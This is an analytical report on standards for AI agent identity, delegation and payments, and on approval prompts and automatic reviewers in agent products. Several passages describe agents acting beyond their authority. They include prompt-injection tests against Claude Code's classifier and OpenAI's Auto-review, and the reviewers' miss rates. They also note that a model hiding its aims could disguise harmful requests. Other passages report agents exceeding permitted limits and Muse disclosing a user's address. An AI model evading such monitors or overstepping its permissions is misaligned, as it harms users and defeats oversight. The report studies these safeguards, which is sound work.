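Posts to the IETF group's mailing list in early September announced new drafts on delegation chains and on tying authority to an exact transaction. Members of the OAuth and WIMSE groups were also discussing how to link an OAuth token to the particular inputs of a tool call. The payment service in the Tokyo booking could then check that the user had approved both payments in general and a charge of $847 to a certain airline.

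Posting a draft takes almost no effort, and most of these have one or two authors and no known users, so all this activity doesn't necessarily mean that the industry is heading for a standards war. AIMS has authors from a large cloud company, a leading AI developer and two major sellers of login software. Their support makes it likely that any common approach to agent identity will build on OAuth. It is much weaker evidence about which delegation format will win, because AIMS doesn't require a particular one.

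### Why delegation between organizations is hardest

Inside one company, the same authorization server can issue, check and withdraw every token. In the Tokyo booking, one company vouches for the agent and another has to decide whether to accept the agent's payment request. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft by a consultant, sets out ten requirements for such cases. It proposes no solution, but it clearly explains why some of the requirements conflict.

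The payment service first needs the agent vendor's public key and has to be sure that the key belongs to that vendor. A public directory could supply the key, but somebody still has to verify which company it belongs to, and no protocol removes that step. The patient who wanted to encrypt an email to her doctor had the same problem. Reece points out that two companies need to verify a key this way only once, because they can sign later keys with earlier ones.

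The service must also verify that the second agent received no more authority than the first one had. OAuth's existing token exchange method can record that one party acts for another, but it doesn't let an outside company check that the authority narrowed at every step.

Withdrawing authority is harder still. The payment service could ask the agent vendor before each charge whether the user's permission is still valid. This would slow down every payment and block them all if the vendor's system failed. It would also reveal to the vendor where and when the user spends money. To avoid this, the service could keep its own copy of a list of withdrawn permissions. But if it updates the list every ten minutes, a user who cancels the booking could still be charged almost ten minutes later. More frequent updates shorten that gap but bring back some of the drawbacks of asking each time.

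Before charging a card, the service must check both that the agent has permission to make payments and that the user has the right to use that card. If it checks only the agent's permission, an attacker might get the agent to charge another customer's card. If the agent inherits all of the user's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gains all of the user's access.

For the riskiest actions, Reece wants a person to approve the exact action, and the service to accept each approval only once. This would prevent the accidental second charge of $847, because the repeated request would need a new approval. The request would have to include the approval in a form that the payment service could check independently.

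Not all engineers accept the assumption that authority should shrink at every step. In the agentproto session, Justin Richer said that what people call attenuation often expands rights within a limited area. The payment agent, for example, may need access to bank systems that the traveller could never use herself. A rule that no agent may have a permission its user lacks would then block an ordinary payment.

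Some obstacles have little to do with cryptography. Surapani and colleagues point out that two organizations must translate each other's permissions, so that "book travel" at one corresponds to the right set of actions at the other. They also need to settle whose records to rely on when a chain of agents causes harm. Contracts will probably have to cover much of this, and negotiating them with many partners takes time.

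The problem is easier when both sides trust the same identity provider, as they can when a company's staff use software from several vendors. AIMS recommends an OAuth extension here, and MCP's enterprise-managed authorization already uses it. Delegation between organizations will therefore probably work for employees well before it works for a private traveller whose agent, airline and payment firm share no login service.

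Even if a solution met all of Reece's requirements, an agent could still misuse authority it legitimately holds, for example after a prompt injection. If the agent also had the user's password or a logged-in browser session, it could act without using the delegation chain.

### What NIST can contribute

NIST has taken a different role from the IETF. In a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues describe a possible demonstration project and ask companies for comments on how to identify agents and control their access. NIST followed the paper with a post in August and ten design tenets in October.

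Companies are free to ignore all three, because NIST doesn't regulate them. Its advice usually gains force when someone else requires it, such as a government department buying software, a regulator or a large customer.

NIST can also help an industry coordinate without legal force. It ran the competition that selected the main post-quantum encryption method, which let browser makers all adopt the same one. Its work on agents has not yet produced a choice that specific, so two vendors can follow the same general principles and still not accept each other's tokens. The planned practice guide could do more if it shows products from several companies working together using particular standards.

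### Is the field still "pre-convergent"?

The survey by Surapani and colleagues remains the broadest review of these efforts. They started with about 180 works and kept 89, including research papers, published standards and drafts. They labelled each by type so that readers could distinguish tested systems from untested proposals. They compared existing methods with seven requirements for agent authorization and concluded that the field was "pre-convergent". Because it was a narrative review, its choice of sources and its ratings involve more judgement than a systematic count would.

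The survey covers developments through mid-2026 and treats AIMS as a draft proposal. The IETF recorded the adoption of AIMS on 9 September. This is real progress for agent identity because a recognized group is now responsible for the text. It doesn't overturn the verdict, since AIMS leaves the format of delegation chains and permission rules open.

Surapani and colleagues found some agreement among early proposals for delegation. The proposals generally aim to record the whole delegation chain, narrow authority at each step, tie it to a particular task and leave evidence for an audit. The survey describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Designs that share all four aims can still use incompatible tokens.

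The survey identifies the main unsolved problems as run-time enforcement and limits on aggregation, in which an agent combines several permitted actions to reach a result that nobody approved. An assistant with separate permission to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer private relationships that none of those sources reveals alone. None of Reece's ten requirements covers this, because they concern whether a particular agent may take a particular action. A service could check every token correctly and still be unable to detect what the agent had already learned elsewhere.

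## Competing standards for payments by agents

The Tokyo booking ends with a charge to a card. Unlike most other agent actions, card payments have rules for deciding who bears a loss. When a cardholder disputes a charge, her bank, the merchant's bank and the merchant follow a fixed procedure that determines which of them pays. Companies in this business therefore have a direct reason to want evidence of consent. Since 2025, several of the largest have proposed ways to record consent, and their proposals overlap and partly compete.

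### What a merchant and a bank need to know

Before accepting an agent's order, the airline and the user's bank need to know whether a real cardholder consented, what she agreed to buy and the most she agreed to pay. They also want to know who will pay if something goes wrong.

When a person shops online, she sees the order, presses a button and may enter a code from her bank. SecurityBrief UK notes that card security, from chip and PIN to one-time codes, has always assumed a human is present. If an agent places the order, the bank still sees the amount and the merchant but may not see what the shopper authorized. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

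Suppose the agent pays $847 for a Wednesday flight when the user wanted Tuesday. The card is genuine, the price is under the $1,500 limit, and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. US law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card at $50, but use is unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. This user gave her agent authority. She, the airline, her bank and the agent's vendor could each argue that someone else should pay. The existing rules are much clearer about who pays for charges on a stolen card than about who pays for an agent's mistake.

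### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user won't be present when the agent finds a flight, the version in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* works like this:

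1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates with her conditions, such as one ticket to Tokyo on Tuesday for at most $1,500. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
2. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves and signs.
3. The agent finds the $847 fare, and the airline sends it a signed description of the order.
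4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact order. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the airline's description, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate against her conditions and releases a payment credential. The airline checks the checkout mandate in the same way.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the money. The agent receives signed receipts.

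If the user is present, she sees the finished order and signs the closed mandates herself.

In the Wednesday example, the airline should refuse the order at step 5 because the date breaks a condition the user signed. If it accepted the order anyway, the mandates would show who made the mistake. This is much better evidence than an ordinary card payment leaves, provided the conditions were right. But the agent drafts them from the user's request, and she may approve them without noticing that the agent left out the date.

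The protocol also lets a merchant rely on a list of trusted agent companies instead of the user's signature. The airline then has only the company's assurance that she approved. A single company may play several or all of the roles, which makes its checks less independent than the list of steps suggests.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, but one of its rules depends on the agent behaving well. To prevent a second purchase, the agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt. This would stop an honest agent from paying twice after a lost confirmation, but a hijacked agent could still show the same mandate to two airlines, and neither would know about the other. The company holding the card details could catch this only if it tracked the agent's use of each mandate.

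The specification does not cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, which the Tokyo booking requires. It also leaves out how banks should use the evidence in a dispute. Few companies seem to have tested any of this with real customers. Although the specification's lists of partners are long, Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, had found no verified deployment outside Google as of 28 July 2026.

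### OpenAI and Stripe's checkout

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that they made the protocol open source so that any retailer could connect to ChatGPT.

In the original design, the airline would send ChatGPT the order and its total. The user would see both and press a button. OpenAI would then ask a payment processor for a short-lived token that worked only for that airline and only up to $847. The airline would charge the token through its usual processor and remain the seller.

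The token limits how much a dishonest merchant or a thief could take. But the user signs nothing, so the best record of her approval is probably in OpenAI's logs. That matters more when an agent buys something days after she gave it instructions than when she has just looked at the order.

ACP struggled even though it was easier to adopt than a system of signed mandates. Instant Checkout was gone by 4 March 2026, five months after its launch, according to Forkast. OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts. TechRound reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there, and that few merchants offered the feature. ChatGPT apps can still take payments, but Forrester finds that most merchants with apps seem to send buyers to their own websites. Buyers approve their orders there as usual, so these purchases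 do not need a new standard.

### The Visa and Mastercard schemes

The card networks start with an advantage, since merchants and banks already follow their rules. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent buying from an airline signs its requests to the airline's website. The airline looks up the agent's key in a directory to tell a registered agent from an unknown bot. Visa replaces the user's card number with a token, and the agent pays within limits the user has set. The airline processes the charge much like any other Visa payment.

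In June 2026, Visa agreed to bring this kind of payment into ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that agents would be able to buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Visa's earlier attempts had covered one retailer or a small group. The controls include spending caps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026). The two companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), so it was too early to judge how well users would understand what they were approving.

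Mastercard allows only registered agents to use its Agent Pay system. It has also developed Verifiable Intent, partly with Google, to prove what a user authorized. The user signs a statement of their conditions, and the signature is usually linked to a login on their phone or computer. When someone buys a flight, the airline would see the parts of the statement about the flight, and the buyer's bank would see the parts about the payment. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines how companies pass consent along, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two can work together or separately.

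Visa and Mastercard both have live agent payments in Europe. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Visa's announcement of transactions with more than 30 banks and merchants, and Mastercard's statement that all its European card issuers can now handle Agent Pay. Neither figure shows how often people use these systems. The fraud-prevention company Oscilar described one of the first Mastercard purchases as "carefully staged". In that purchase, an assistant found concert tickets within a budget and paid after its owner said yes.

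Birch also argues that registration with a network doesn't give a merchant portable, legally recognized proof of who is behind an agent and what that person authorized. Verifiable Intent should supply some of this proof, but a court or a rival network would still have to accept it.

| Proposal | Main backers | Use by late 2026 | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, now developed through the FIDO Alliance | Early pilots | Signed conditions, a signed order and receipts |
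| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Its first major product closed in March 2026 | A limited payment token and the companies' own records |
| Visa | Visa, with OpenAI as a partner | Live payments in Europe | The agent's signature and the user's limits |
| Mastercard | Mastercard, with Google on Verifiable Intent | Live payments in Europe | A registered agent's token and, with Verifiable Intent, signed conditions |

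### Attempts at a common layer

On 28 April 2026, Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop payment specifications from the two designs. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, would work on how users authorize agents in general. Stripe is therefore the only main backer of the four proposals without a chair in either group.

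The alliance also certifies products. Shikiar, its chief executive, says certification will ensure that products follow the specifications. Certification could eventually work like the Wi-Fi label if banks or merchants insist on it. But that may take years, judging by the alliance's earlier work. It launched in 2013, and passkeys didn't arrive on most phones until 2022.

EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, may matter more to banks. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own it. It announced its work on agents in November 2025 and published a draft framework the following September (EMVCo, 2026). The draft proposes "Intent Services", shared records that merchants and banks could consult before, during and after a payment. Such a record could show that an agent had already spent $847 of a $1,500 budget, which two airlines could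 not discover from separate copies of a mandate. The records would also give whoever ran the service a detailed view of people's spending.

Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the framework creates no requirements for merchants and that specifications could follow later.

A third effort began on 10 September, when Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company with its own agent protocol, started work on recognizing one another's trusted agents. This might let agent vendors avoid registering separately with each network. But the three will keep their own approval and risk processes, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). An agent that all three recognize could still be subject to three sets of rules about what it may buy.

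New proposals also keep appearing. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that in October Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. According to GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, the programme for a November conference session, there were at least half a dozen competing protocols, and the platforms processing agents' transactions had not converged on any of them.

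That count may exaggerate the conflict, because some of these protocols do different jobs. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, predicts a stack of protocols with no single winner. A merchant could use one to describe its products, another to recognize agents and a third to check consent. The real contest is over whose record of consent a bank will accept, and whether the same record works on every network.

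### Why shoppers chose SSL over SET

The card networks have tried to introduce signed consent before. In 1995, Visa and Microsoft backed one protocol for online card payments, while Mastercard backed another with Netscape and IBM. The two sides agreed in February 1996 to merge their work into Secure Electronic Transaction (SET) and published version 1.0 in May 1997.

A shopper using SET needed special wallet software and a certificate that linked her to her card. The software made one fingerprint of the order and another of the payment details, then signed the two together. The merchant could read the order but not the card number, and the bank could read the payment details but not the order. Both could check that the order and payment details belonged together. AP2's linked mandates separate the information in a similar way.

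The alternative was an ordinary web form protected by SSL, which hid the shopper's card number from eavesdroppers on its way to the merchant. But the merchant might then store the number carelessly, and it had no proof that the shopper owned the card.

Shoppers had little reason to choose SET. Their browsers already supported SSL, and the $50 cap limited what they could lose to fraud. Merchants had more to lose, because banks usually took back the money for disputed online sales. But a merchant that insisted on SET would have turned away every shopper without SET wallet software.

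Suppose a shop makes $100,000 a month in honest online sales, earns a 25% margin on them and loses $1,000 a month to fraud. Each 1% of honest customers who leave costs the shop $250 in monthly profit, so requiring SET makes it worse off if more than 4% leave, even if SET stops all the fraud. In the late 1990s, nearly all honest customers would have left. The banks would also have had to issue certificates to millions of cardholders, mainly to prevent losses that fell on merchants.

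The networks settled their dispute over standards in about a year but failed to get the resulting standard adopted. The companies that were liable throughout could not make shoppers change their behavior.

### How long buyer authentication took

Visa tried again in 2001 with 3-D Secure, which sent the shopper to her own bank's page to enter a password, so she no longer needed a wallet or a certificate. From 2003, Visa also made the cardholder's bank, instead of the merchant's side, bear the loss from many fraudulent payments if the merchant had tried to use 3-D Secure, even when the shopper had not enrolled. A merchant could therefore benefit before its customers enrolled, which removed much of the first adopters' problem.

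Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson argued in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) that 3-D Secure was badly designed but spread because banks and merchants had incentives to adopt it. Many merchants still avoided it, especially in the United States, because the extra authentication step drove customers away.

A 2015 EU law eventually made stronger checks compulsory, requiring two independent proofs of identity for most electronic payments, with some exemptions. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020. That deadline came more than 23 years after SET and about 19 years after 3-D Secure. The United States still has no equivalent rule.

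### Will liability make convergence faster?

Payments by agents could avoid some of SET's problems. Software can create and check mandates automatically, and many people already have passkeys on their phones. AP2 lets merchants delegate their checks to a payment processor, so one processor could add support for thousands of shops, and far fewer organizations would have to act, as with post-quantum encryption.

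The weak option is still convenient, because an agent can type a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the merchant may not know that a program placed the order. Mastercard can refuse unregistered agents in Agent Pay, but it can't easily refuse an agent that looks like a person with a valid card. The networks would need a marker that identifies agents' payments before they could apply different rules to those payments. EMVCo may develop one, but a dishonest or badly made agent could omit it.

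A network can also charge more for risky payments instead of refusing them. Merchants have generally paid higher fees for online sales than for sales in a shop, where the card is present. If networks also charged more for agent purchases made without signed consent, those purchases could continue for years. Most agent payments might then use signed consent without ever reaching the third threshold.

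Each network also benefits from keeping its own scheme. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in payments between businesses is shifting to whoever decides what software may do. A network that registers agents, stores users' limits and judges disputes can charge for all three. An agent vendor that builds its product around one network's directory will also find it harder to leave. Full interoperability would weaken that advantage, which may explain why the September agreement covers recognition of agents but leaves approval to each company.

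This argument is strong against convergence on a single scheme but weaker against a shared record of consent. Visa and Mastercard have used common chip-card specifications since the 1990s while competing for banks and setting their own fees. They could also share a format for mandates, because a bank that issues both kinds of card would prefer to handle disputes in one format. Merchants would also prefer one format, but payment processors can translate between formats, which reduces the pressure to agree.

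Payment standards will probably converge sooner than standards for delegation between organizations in general, at least on a published format, because six networks can write rules for most of the world's card payments, while nobody can require every software company to accept the same delegation token. A common format for consent would not settle what an agent may do with email or files, though, and the SET case shows that publishing a standard does not guarantee its adoption.

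A change in the card networks' liability rules would be stronger evidence of convergence than another alliance. If Visa or Mastercard shifted liability away from merchants that hold a standard record of the user's consent, as Visa did for 3-D Secure in 2003, merchants would immediately have a reason to check for that record.

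## Approval prompts and default permissions in agent products

A signed mandate can show what a shopper agreed to buy, but most agent actions leave no such record. Once an agent has a valid token for someone's mailbox or files, the product it runs in determines which actions need approval first. No shared standard covers this, so each company chooses its own defaults, which apply to every user who doesn't change them.

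### What four products do by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. In March 2026 it still needed approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran, a default that Anthropic described as "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By November, new interactive sessions started in "auto mode" on every plan. Anthropic's documentation sets out how Claude Code then handles an action:

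1. It applies any rules that the user or her employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode.
2. It reads files and edits those in the project folder without review, apart from some protected files. It asks the user the first time it reads something outside the folder.
3. A second AI model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way.
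5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier normally lets Claude install software libraries that the project already lists and upload code to the project's own repository. It blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval". In this mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the current folder but asks before using the internet or going beyond the folder. Codex would normally ask before downloading a library that Claude Code could install without a prompt.

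Personal agents work mainly in a user's online accounts. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse both date from September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that each dot has its own computer and that users define what it may do on its own. Meta also gives each user's Muse a separate computer in the cloud. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says that the agent never sees real credentials and that all its contact with the outside world goes through a "Sentinel" it cannot override.

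Meta and OpenAI both require the user to approve purchases. Meta's Muse needs a separate approval for each one, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a similar rule for OpenAI's Dots agents, including a security check such as a fingerprint scan.

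| Product | Goes ahead without asking | Asks the user | Confinement | Turning prompts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Edits in the project folder, and most actions the classifier approves | First read outside the folder, and after repeated blocks | Optional sandbox | Most are already off, and a start-up flag also removes the classifier |
| Codex | Edits and routine commands in the project folder | Internet access and anything outside the folder | Sandbox with no internet access | The user enables another mode in settings or uses a start-up flag |
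| Dots | Whatever the user's rules allow | Every purchase | Separate computer | Users can change their rules, but purchases still need approval |
| Muse | Background work such as comparing products | Every purchase | Separate computer and the Sentinel | Saving a card does not remove the purchase prompt |

As of May 2026, a single start-up flag nicknamed "yolo" turned off both the sandbox and the approval prompts in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code has a similar option, but a project's own settings file cannot turn it on, which prevents a malicious project from disabling the checks when a programmer downloads and opens it.

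An agent can ask for approval of a purchase at checkout, but other serious actions may have no obvious moment for a prompt. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that one user asked Muse to handle a second-hand sale. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the user's home address and arranged a pickup without the user realizing that someone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on approval he had already given. Unlike a disputed charge, which a bank can refund, the disclosure of an address can't be reversed.

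Some products let users choose which actions need approval based on risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The default appears to be "Allow low-risk actions", in which ChatGPT approves minor actions itself and may ask about or refuse higher-risk ones, which can include sending an email. These rules are for ChatGPT in general and may not match those for Dots. The French company Mistral is stricter. Its agent, Work, stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

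### How often people approve prompts or avoid them

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts or users the figure covers.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as allowing anything that runs in Python. It's unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. Even in the second case, about 24% of active users had given Claude almost unlimited permission to run commands.

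Overall, 62% of users had at some point skipped the prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior inside the company, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

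The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would approve most of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is supposed to catch dangerous actions, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from OpenAI's staff.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

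The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what, and they weren't working on their own code. Programmers with their own files at risk might be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no decision. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

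If those seven refusals were correct, a person would have had to read about 100 requests for each one that deserved refusal. At ten seconds per request, that is about 17 minutes. The user learns from nearly every prompt that approving is safe, and approving is also the quickest way to get on with her work. She also may not understand the command well enough to judge it.

A user who tires of approval prompts can write a broad approval rule or turn the prompts off, as many of Anthropic's users did. A strict default may therefore protect users less than a milder one, because it leads some of them to choose no protection.

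People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single action. The 39% suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how well they notice danger, because some of them probably rejected plans because they disagreed about how to do the work.

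### Automatic reviewers and the evidence for them

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to constant approval prompts by having a second model review risky actions. They released their versions about a month apart in spring 2026, with no standard to follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that users could already avoid the prompts by either using a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, or skipping every check, which was usually unsafe.

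In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped just six that the classifier missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

However, automatic review lets agents work for longer and take more actions. The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 11%. If those rates held in real use, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands in total only if agents attempted about eight times as many.

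Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

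In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of them, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without any checks, so the classifier had almost no room to lower the rate.

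The results for Codex are stronger evidence that automatic review works. Attacks on one of OpenAI's models succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these figures. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included other categories, such as deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the missed cases were not serious. They also report that people and automated attackers sometimes misled Auto-review, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. A model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request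 look innocent.

An automatic reviewer should also enforce instructions the user gives in conversation, such as telling Claude not to upload anything. But it finds these instructions by rereading the conversation, and they may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written "deny" rule avoids this problem, but the user has to know about it and set it up.

### Android's slow change

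Google faced a similar problem with Android apps. From 2008, Android showed people a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept all of them or not install it. Someone who wanted a game but didn't want to share their contacts couldn't refuse just that permission.

*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The list of permissions appeared after people had decided they wanted the app, and its wording gave them little idea of what the app would do.

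In October 2015, Android 6.0 introduced run-time prompts. An app now had to request permission when it first needed something sensitive, such as the camera or the user's location, and the user could refuse and still keep the app. Apps built for earlier versions still received all their permissions at installation, though users of Android 6.0 could withdraw them later in the phone's settings. Developers could therefore avoid the prompts by continuing to build for an old version.

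Google closed this gap in stages. From August 2018, its app store required new apps to target a version of Android with run-time prompts, and that November it extended the rule to updates of existing apps. Android 14, released in 2023, blocked the installation of apps built for versions before 6.0, partly because malware was using the old rules to avoid the prompts. Google took seven years to change the default and another eight to block new installations of apps that used the old one.

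The comparison with agents has limits. Android's solution was to ask for a permission when an app needed it, which worked because an app asks for the camera once or twice, whereas an agent may need hundreds of decisions a day. Android phones also depended on manufacturers to deliver new versions, and many owners waited a long time or never got one.

### How habits can lock in weak defaults

The earlier models of lock-in relied on network effects, but a programmer's approval settings work equally well whatever settings others choose, so weak defaults would have to persist for other reasons.

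A user who has become used to working without approval prompts over a year will notice every new one, and she already knows how to turn them off. She also has no easy way to tell whether the prompts prevented anything.

Companies may also build their work around broad access. Nuro, which Anthropic lists as a customer, runs research agents overnight and has staff review the results in the morning. If an agent needed approval at midnight, it would have to wait until someone arrived. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since more productive teams may have adopted it sooner. But if managers believe the figure, they will hesitate to bring the prompts back.

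Competition also pushes companies toward fewer approval prompts, because users notice interruptions sooner than weak security. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to gradually give Dots more control over purchases. If a competitor removes its purchase prompt first, OpenAI and Meta will have a reason to follow.

Convenience and security don't always conflict. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to skip the checks entirely, so the more convenient option was probably also safer for them.

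### Changing a default in one update

The strongest reason to doubt this kind of lock-in is that a vendor can change a default for most of its users in a single update. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and began making it the default on 14 August. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation, which removed one reason to turn it off.

Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules that users had already written, such as permission to run anything in Python, so those commands now go to the classifier. Anthropic did not need to persuade users to delete these rules, which apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

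OpenAI has gone further with Codex. On 20 August 2026 it removed an approval setting called "untrusted", and sessions that still requested it stopped with an error message, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Google took 15 years to become that strict with old Android apps. "Untrusted" was one of Codex's more cautious settings, which asked before running any command that wasn't a known, safe way to read information, so its removal shows that a vendor can drop a strict option as quickly as a weak one.

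A new default also doesn't override many of the settings users chose deliberately. A Claude Code user whose personal settings start every session without checks keeps those settings unless she changes them. On some plans, Claude Code offers once to switch her to auto mode, and she can decline.

Vendors are therefore technically able to change defaults within months, but they also need a reason to do so, which public incidents could provide. In 2026, developers including OpenAI (in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*) reported that some of their agents had exceeded their permitted limits. Claude Code's defaults did change that year, but towards fewer prompts, and Anthropic justified this with its research on approval fatigue and its safety tests, not with the incidents. OpenAI still recommended "Ask for approval" for Codex in September.

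Customers can still remove the protections altogether. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, which rules out Full access mode, but it offers that mode to everyone else.

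## A forecast with dates and probabilities

The past cases are a starting point for a forecast. This table counts the years from the start of each standard to each threshold. Like encrypted email, SET, the signed card-payment protocol of the 1990s, never reached majority use.

| Case | Start | Published | Majority use | Weak options refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | 2007 | 5 | 5 to 7 | Not after 19 |
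| SSL and TLS, among encrypted web connections | 1995 | 4 | 2 | 25, for old versions |
| HTTPS, among all page loads | 1995 | 4 | 22 | Not after 31 |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 2022 | 2 | 3 | Not after 4 |
| Wi-Fi replacements for WEP | 2003 | 1 | 3 to 11 | About 10, for new access points |
| Encrypted email | 1991 | No single standard | Not after 35 | Not after 35 |
| SET | 1996 | 1 | Never | Never |

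Where a standard was published, publication took five years at most. Majority use took between two and 22 years. For refusal of the weak option, ten years is a fairer guide than 25, because the longer delays in the table include years before a better option existed. Browser makers dropped older TLS versions 12 years after TLS 1.2 came out, the planned WEP ban came about ten years after WPA, and Google blocked old-style Android apps eight years after it introduced run-time prompts.

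### What separated fast from slow

The number of organizations that had to act probably matters more than anything else in the table. It was small for post-quantum key exchange and in the millions for HTTPS.

It also helps if one side can upgrade without the other. Owners of Wi-Fi networks usually could, but people sending encrypted email needed their recipients to upgrade too.

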